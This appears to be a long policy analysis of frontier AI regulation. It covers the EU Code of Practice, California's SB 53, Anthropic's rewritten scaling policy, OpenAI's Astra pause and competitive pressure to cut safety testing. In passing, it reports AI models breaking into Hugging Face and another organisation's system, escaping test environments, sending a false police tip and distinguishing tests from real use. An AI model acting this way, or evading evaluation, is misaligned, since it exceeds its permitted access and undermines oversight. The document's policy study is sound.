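The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so the list makes the safety commitments look more widespread than they are. Most of the 21 probably signed mainly for the chapters on transparency and copyright.

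xAI did the opposite and signed only the safety chapter. It called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed everything but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. For a common safety floor, xAI's partial signature makes little difference, because the chapter it signed is the one about severe risks.

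Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its duties under the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. If Meta gave outside evaluators ten business days with a model, it might have to explain why that was enough when the Code recommends twenty.

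The Commission warns that developers that refuse to sign the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials know less about how they work. For signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. However, a signatory can withdraw at any time. It would keep its duties under the EU AI Act but lose the easier way of showing compliance.

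The main Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed the EU's code of practice, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, and none of them appears on the Commission's list. If they sell a model with systemic risk in the EU, they have the same legal duties as Meta. They also publish less about their safety work. Zhu found only 12 developers that had published a safety framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and none of the three is among them. American developers therefore have very little information about how carefully DeepSeek tests its models.

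### Anthropic's two frameworks

Most large developers already had some kind of safety framework when SB 53 took effect, so they had to either turn it into a legal document or write a new one. Anthropic wrote a new one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offense, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, and called it "our voluntary safety policy".

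Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP, 2026) and SB 53 use "catastrophic risk" differently. In the RSP, it means dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, while SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic says it deals with legal definitions in separate documents to keep the RSP focused on the risks the company considers most important.

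The separation also has a legal effect. California can enforce the compliance framework against Anthropic, but it probably could not fine the company for breaking a promise that appeared only in the RSP, unless Anthropic had also misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The duty to justify material changes likewise applies to the compliance framework. A developer can therefore put what it is sure of doing in the compliance framework and what it hopes to do in a separate document. OpenAI also has two documents, and its defense against the Midas Project's second complaint depends on which one contains its real promises.

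A reasonable argument for doing this is that lawyers would delete ambitious goals if they all became enforceable. But a reader who sees a commitment in a company's best-known safety document may wrongly assume that the law requires the company to keep it.

The law does seem to have kept some commitments in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. Cyber operations had been under assessment but were never a formal category. According to Anthropic's description two months earlier, its compliance framework covers all three, as SB 53 requires. Without the law, Anthropic might have had no published framework that addressed them.

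Changes to the compliance framework itself are harder to trace. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. As Zhu points out, readers therefore cannot check the changelog against the old texts.

### Dropping the promise to pause

In the December 2025 post that introduced the compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments "as competition intensifies". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its own best-known commitment and explained the decision publicly and at length. SB 53 did not prevent this because the change was public and the commitment was in the voluntary document.

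Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under its "if-then" rules, if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or wait until they were ready.

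Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The highest security level defined by RAND, a research institute, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND says that reaching it is "currently not possible".

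In the new policy, Anthropic gave a further reason, which closely resembles the argument for a common floor. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by then. Anthropic counted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code among the successes its policy had helped bring about, but it evidently did not think they had solved this problem.

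The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft of model weights by foreign states, for example, has moved to the recommendations. The company still commits to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams, in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
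- All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Suppose three companies have highly capable models, and one of them takes few precautions. Neither of Anthropic's commitments would apply, so it could go ahead, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. A law that required the careless company to demonstrate its model's safety would make the second commitment apply. None of the three existing laws sets a standard that would clearly do this.

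Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because the company had gone back on commitments that others had relied on. Williams and Freund were also troubled at first. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have drawn far more public criticism than publishing a report admitting high risk. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

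Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop its old promise after studying the details. The promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. A strict promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the last option. They noted that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

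They also valued Anthropic's addition of a Risk Report, which it now publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. Its contents appear broadly similar to what SB 53 and the Code require developers to send to officials privately, so this voluntary practice gives the public more information than the law does. The weakness is that Anthropic mostly assesses itself, since its policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances.

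Williams and Freund's strongest criticism starts from Anthropic's own argument that only rules for the whole industry can solve the problem. If so, the company should push hard for such rules, and in early 2026 they thought it wasn't pushing hard enough.

### The other developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had frameworks before SB 53 required them. OpenAI has since added a second document, and it began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The other three revised their existing frameworks. By the time Zhu collected the frameworks, Google DeepMind had published four labelled versions, xAI five and Meta two.

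All of them therefore had something to publish, but they differ in how they inform readers of changes. Anthropic has marked up every edit to the RSP since version 2.2. xAI has explained none of its four revisions, although any material revision made since SB 53 took effect should have come with a justification. For nine files in Zhu's collection, developers changed the text but kept the same web address or version label, so people who downloaded a framework at different times could be reading different commitments without knowing it.

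### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond what the laws require. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

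OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things that a visitor with a month's access to one model cannot. They might see that staff skipped a promised test, or that a model still in training behaved strangely. California officials mostly lack this information because SB 53 gives them summaries and no inspectors.

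The arrangements are voluntary. Each company negotiated its own terms and can presumably end them, and its competitors have no duty to do anything similar. A company could make its arrangement more binding by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53, since it would then have to keep the promise or publish a revision with a reason. California's proposals of November 2026, by contrast, would require independent testing of every company.

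### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, but most of the industry had fought the bill or tried to narrow it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. OpenAI, which lobbied against it, sent Governor Newsom a letter in August 2025 asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already planned to sign the Code, so this would have spared it most of the new duties.

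Other money went into elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. Brockman contributed as an individual, not on OpenAI's behalf. The network wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. In November 2025 it chose as its first target Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress.

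Meta set up its own political committees in 2025, one for California and another for state elections around the country, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

SB 53 costs a large developer little, so companies and investors seem more likely to be spending on this scale to prevent stricter laws than to respond to the existing ones.

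### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after two of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described the company as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and none of the escapes had triggered a duty to report.

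OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its narrow definition of these incidents included conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, so California would learn more about similar accidents than about different ones. The definition would probably not cover a model that escaped a test environment but reached nobody else's systems, or one that sent a false tip to the police.

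OpenAI had by then started adopting such safeguards itself. It had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could add stronger security, and it said the new controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI therefore had an obvious interest in a law that would impose the same delays on its competitors, and it also had a damaged reputation to repair. Neither motive makes the proposal bad, and a duty to monitor would fill a gap in SB 53, which lets each developer decide how closely to watch its own models.

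### Anthropic's proposals to Congress

When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was asking Congress for a similar transparency law with "flexible, lightweight requirements". By June 2026 it wanted a considerably stricter law, which would require developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, show how they had reduced each risk, publish the results and answer to an agency that could act on them (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The spending test would apply to some well-funded start-ups that the state laws treat as small because they have no revenue yet.

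In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Judging by Hashim's account in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the draft was weaker than the June proposal in several respects.

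| Subject | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Draft bill leaked in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | Congress should displace them only if federal rules are at least as strict | Would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Outside evaluators | No financial ties to the developer; a rating and assignment system to stop companies picking the most lenient | No standards or licenses; evaluators certify themselves |
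| Dangerous models | Government can block or deter their release | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the June terms on state law and evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the power to block models and warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", a concern that seems to have shaped much of the October draft.

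The draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act in the draft's rules on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research.

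*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft translated the June proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. His reply may explain the preemption clause, but not how a system for rating and assigning evaluators became one in which evaluators certify themselves.

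Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories of all frontier companies. His proposals would also let the government block risky training, whereas the earlier ones dealt mainly with release. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic already does some of these things voluntarily and that the proposals were received coolly outside the company.

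### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry or its leading firms have gotten the government to write rules that serve their own interests. Anthropic's proposals have drawn such accusations all year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

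Sacks had also complained about the October draft because he thought its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A new competitor may be unable to afford compliance costs that a large laboratory can absorb. This objection has some merit as training gets cheaper, but it would be weaker if the bill kept the revenue and spending thresholds from June, which most start-ups would not reach for years.

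Other critics accept that AI needs regulation but object to who is designing it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it proposed to slow everyone down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

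The usual reply is that a company already meeting a standard has good reason to want its rivals bound by it, and that this is how a common floor is supposed to work. The company's self-interest doesn't show whether the law would make models safer, which depends on the particular rule.

The 60 to 90 day wait is difficult to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors, because it would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model, quite possibly Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture fits the October draft better, though not for the reason Sacks gave. The draft would have made it harder for courts and regulators to stop a dangerous model, which would have protected Anthropic and every other large developer without requiring them to be more careful.

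## Whether the laws change the incentive to cut safety work

An invented example shows what a law has to do to stop developers from cutting testing to release first. Two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models, and each can test for one week or four. If one launches three weeks before the other, it takes $150 million of business from its rival. A developer that tests for only one week loses an average of $60 million through accidents, lawsuits and repairs that longer testing would have prevented. The example leaves out harm to the public because neither company pays for it.

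The table gives the result for A and then for B, in millions of dollars, compared with both testing for four weeks.

| A tests for | B tests for | No law | Law requiring four weeks | Law requiring each to follow its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Four weeks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 if both promised four |
| One week | Four weeks | +90, −150 | Illegal | +90, −150 if A promised one and B four |
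| Four weeks | One week | −150, +90 | Illegal | −150, +90 if A promised four and B one |
| One week | One week | −60, −60 | Illegal | −60, −60 if both promised one |

With no law, A does better by testing for one week, whatever B does. If B tests for four weeks, A gains $90 million instead of nothing. If B tests for one week, A loses $60 million instead of $150 million. B faces the same choice, so both test for one week and each loses $60 million. If both obey a law that requires four weeks of testing, each avoids that loss.

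SB 53 works more like the last column. Companies choose how much testing to do when they write their plans instead of in the week of the launch, but the payoffs are the same. If B has promised four weeks of testing, A gains $90 million by promising one. B may even be worse off than with no law, because it could otherwise have cut its own testing and lost $60 million instead of $150 million. B can revise its plan, since SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, but this means A could never rely much on B's promise.

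A could change the outcome by promising four weeks if B's plan also requires four, and one week otherwise. B would then get nothing by promising four weeks and lose $60 million by promising one, so it should promise four. This works only if B can read A's plan, believes A will follow it, and cannot change its own plan at the last minute. SB 53 helps with the first two conditions but not the third.

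### Fines compared with a two-week lead

A company that already has a legal duty to test may still gain by breaking it. Take the developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue from the earlier discussion of penalties, and suppose that launching two weeks early raises its revenue by a tenth during those two weeks:

$20 billion × 2/52 × 0.1 ≈ $77 million

The tenth is a guess. Profit would be smaller than revenue, but some of the new customers might stay for years. If the company cares only about money, a penalty deters it when:

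chance of being caught × cost if caught > gain from launching early

The fines in the table below are the legal maximums, apart from one smaller European fine. The estimated cost of a European restriction is $625 million, which assumes that the developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU and loses half of that revenue for three months.

| Consequence | Cost if caught | Chance of being caught needed to cancel the gain |
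|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | None is high enough |
| One repeat violation of the RAISE Act (from 2027) | $3 million | None is high enough |
| EU fine at a tenth of the maximum | $60 million | None is high enough |
| Maximum EU fine | $600 million | 13% |
| Three-month EU restriction, no fine | $625 million | 12% |
| Maximum EU fine and the restriction | $1,225 million | 6% |

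California would have to prove 77 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to cancel the company's gain from launching early. New York would have to prove 27 if every violation after the first counted as a repeat. In the EU, the outcome depends heavily on how large a fine the Commission chooses. If the company expects a fine near the maximum, a one-in-seven chance of being caught is enough to cancel the gain. If it expects a tenth of the maximum, it would profit from launching early even if it were certain to be caught.

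A developer's chance of being caught also depends on which duty it breaks. Anyone can see that a developer has published no framework, but a test that staff shortened from four weeks to two may leave no public trace. The AI Office can demand the records, but its small evaluation unit cannot examine every test closely.

The company could also avoid the European risk by launching early only in the United States. With three quarters of its revenue outside the EU, it would keep about $58 million of the gain and risk a $1 million fine under SB 53 if it broke its published framework. If it made no commitments about American launches in that framework, it would not risk a fine for launching early.

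SB 53's fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves, but companies usually consider more than the fine when deciding whether to obey a law. Directors dislike being told by their lawyers that a plan is illegal, and a proven violation can support other lawsuits and drive away customers. These consequences may well matter more than the fines.

### Clauses about careless rivals

Several developers' frameworks take account of what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the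 other AI developer".

These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions, where the conditions do not apply. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A careless release by another developer could therefore make OpenAI's release look more acceptable without any announced change.

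Google's clause is looser. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable partly by looking at other publicly available models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also accept a model's security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models. The framework does not require Google to stay ahead of the weaker company or to disclose that it relied on the comparison.

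Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a similar argument but requires Anthropic to disclose it. If Anthropic believes the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little, it must explain the comparison in its public Risk Report, along with what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also commits to a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it doesn't promise to delay a model for this.

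Anthropic's earlier policies also allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals did not match them, as the person who led the 2026 rewrite notes in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Meta also compares models, but does so to anticipate a new model's risks and choose tests. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a "reference class" of similar models, from Meta and other companies, that staff use for this. Such a comparison can make a company more careful, for example if another company's similar model has already caused an incident.

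It is sensible for companies to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already present. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's refusal to release it protects nobody and may send customers to a less careful competitor. But if every company reasons this way, small increases can compound. Ten releases that each add 10 percent to the existing risk would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level, though nobody ever approved a large increase. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

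A fixed baseline avoids this drift. One tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document the company wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code, covers models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release this year cannot move the threshold. Anthropic similarly defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

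### What the laws do about these clauses

SB 53 allows a competitor clause. It requires a developer to describe its approach and follow it, and a clause that lowers the safeguards under stated conditions is part of that approach. A developer that uses a clause already in its published framework has probably complied without having to publish a revision. The state laws also make a comparison, since their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere.

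SB 53 does make it risky to use such a clause secretly. According to the law firm ZwillGen, its ban on misleading statements covers what a large developer says about following its own framework. A company that lowered its safeguards because of a rival and kept advertising the old ones could therefore break the law.

The European rules leave developers less room to weaken safeguards in response to competitors. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to mitigate systemic risks and contains no exception for what rivals do. Signatories to the Code must also justify a model's remaining risk to the AI Office. METR (2025) notes that the Code commits them to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and a promise to match whoever has the weakest safeguards would be hard to describe that way. But a signatory could cite rivals' models in its justification, and the AI Office would have to decide how much weight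 to give them.

In the invented example, a promise that depended on the rival's plan could lead both companies to test for four weeks. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors once all of them can show strong safety measures resembles such a promise, but it appears only in the voluntary policy. OpenAI's competitor clause is likewise in its older framework and not in the one it wrote for regulators. The laws therefore do little to enforce the promises that come closest to solving the problem.

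### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's handling of Astra, an unreleased model, is the best test so far of whether a published commitment can slow a developer down. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

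OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A competitor that monitors its models less closely avoids that ongoing expense.

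This is evidence that a written commitment can affect a valuable model, but much weaker evidence that the laws did so. OpenAI's explanation of 18 August cites the Hugging Face break-in and its own voluntary framework, and mentions no law. SB 53 may have given some legal backing to the delay of Astra's release, because OpenAI's regulatory framework defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same words and says the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the regulatory framework covers internal models only "in some cases", so the training pause, probably the more expensive step, depended mainly on the voluntary one.

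The state fines are also too small to explain the decision. A simpler explanation is that the break-in had changed what OpenAI expected an accident to cost. If the average loss from short testing in the invented example rises from $60 million to $200 million, a developer that launches early against a slower rival loses $50 million. Against a fast rival, it loses $200 million by launching early and $150 million by testing for four weeks. Each developer now does better with four weeks of testing, whatever the other does, even without a law. But this depends on a company believing in the accident before it happens, and memories of one may fade.

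The laws also did not make OpenAI's main competitor wait. A week after the first announcement about Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, since its models and security were different. But both companies made their own judgments under the same laws, and only OpenAI stopped work.

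OpenAI's response also counts against the bleakest version of the racing argument. The company delayed a flagship model while a close rival carried on, and it did not invoke the competitor clause in its August explanation or in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. The large training run had restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI by then considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Neither post gives the original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

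The pause also showed that a commitment is weaker when the company that made it can rewrite it. OpenAI's framework had said the company expected to update it before any model became critical. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes announced that day made the framework stricter, but a company that revises a rule while the rule is delaying a product has a reason to loosen it.

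### What rivals, staff and regulators learn

Publication could reduce racing by letting careful companies see that their competitors are careful too. Greater transparency may also make companies want to look at least as responsible as their rivals, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) predicts. OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators came a month after Anthropic announced its own, which is consistent with this effect. But both companies acted voluntarily, and OpenAI may already have been planning its agreements.

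Seeing what a rival is doing can also make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that if one company discloses a large shift of computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to make the same shift. They suggest giving such figures privately to regulators or auditors and publishing only a summary. Publishing frameworks has not clearly raised standards either, since Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

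SB 53 protects safety staff who report that their company has broken a written promise, which gives managers a reason to take those promises seriously. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice if a manager skipped a promised test.

It is hard to tell whether this has stopped anyone. A successful internal complaint might leave no public record, because the company would run the test. The most visible staff action of 2026 was instead an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers were mostly concerned about dangers that the laws allow, and SB 53's whistleblower protection gives most employees little help with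 those.

Finally, regulators could use what they learn to write a stronger safety floor. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see this as the purpose of SB 53. By that measure, California's November 2026 recommendations at first look like a success for the law.

But the events that prompted the recommendations became public mainly through company announcements and the Attorney General's investigation. SB 53's confidential reports may still have helped, since the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted Cal OES, which receives those reports. If the legislature adopts a common testing standard, SB 53 will have helped end the race, though probably less than the accident did.

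### Competition without a release

A company can race to develop stronger models without selling them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

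A company competing only for customers would not withhold a strong model, because it would lose revenue. If a company does withhold one, fear of an accident, a lawsuit or a regulator might have started to outweigh the gain from launching first. But the company may still use the model to speed up its own research, which may matter more to it than the revenue. If the model doubles the speed of research, using it internally four weeks earlier gives the company four extra weeks of progress towards the next model. The company is then tempted to shorten testing before internal use begins, when no customer or outside evaluator may have seen the model.

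The companies' own rules often become weaker at this point. For models that could help people cause severe harm, Google requires its deployment safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level only for external release. For models that could accelerate AI research, it also requires this for high-risk internal uses, but not for further development. Anthropic commits to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis is published.

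The EU's rules may not cover purely internal use, so a developer could avoid the Code's full risk assessment by keeping a model inside the company, while still using it to catch up with a rival. There is no evidence that either company is considering internal-only models for this reason.

### Calls for pacing

By autumn, the leaders of several companies were asking for restraints on AI development that the laws do not provide. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

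These calls roughly fit the invented example. Two companies that each lose $60 million by racing should both want a law that makes them stop, even while each continues to test for one week. A company can therefore keep racing and ask for regulation without being hypocritical. Google makes the same point in its framework, noting that some safeguards would protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

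The calls also suggest that the people running these companies do not think the existing laws have removed the pressure. SB 53 had been in force for eight months when Amodei published the September essay, and the AI Office could already fine developers. This evidence is limited, because a company gives up little by asking for a rule and may improve its reputation. The proposals also go well beyond a minimum period of testing. A law could require every developer to test for four weeks and still not affect how quickly models improve, which the leaders say worries them most.

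### Why the effect is hard to isolate

A good study would compare how long developers tested similar models before and after the laws took effect. The public record has only scattered data for this comparison. In early 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In 2026, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its statement that the safeguards were sufficient. These examples suggest that reviews became longer, but the earlier reports concerned routine practice, while the Astra case was an emergency.

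Longer testing is not necessarily better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Four weeks of testing in 2026 may therefore reveal less than four weeks did in 2024. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. Those releases came before SB 53 took effect, so similar caution in 2026 is not necessarily due to that law.

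The timing makes the problem worse. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, the EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra five days later. OpenAI says it paused some research immediately after the break-in, so the first steps probably came before the AI Office could punish anyone. But the company had known the enforcement date for two years and may have taken it into account.

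Companies faced other pressures in the same weeks. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reported that Meta had disclosed that one of its models hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. It also reported that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. California's investigation followed in September. Any of these could persuade a company to test for longer. So could the models' abilities, because a developer has more to worry about when its system can break into well-protected computers.

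There is also no good comparison group. Most of the leading American developers have to comply with both the California and EU rules, while the Chinese developers that the rules don't reach in practice differ in their customers, computing power and government. Comparing the same company's American and European release dates might help, since the Code's assessment applies only to the European launch. Consistently later European releases would suggest that the Code delays them, although translation, privacy rules and marketing can also cause delays.

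Better records of the time and resources developers spend on evaluations would help more. Meta has committed to publish this information when it releases a frontier model. If other developers did the same, researchers could at least see whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch.
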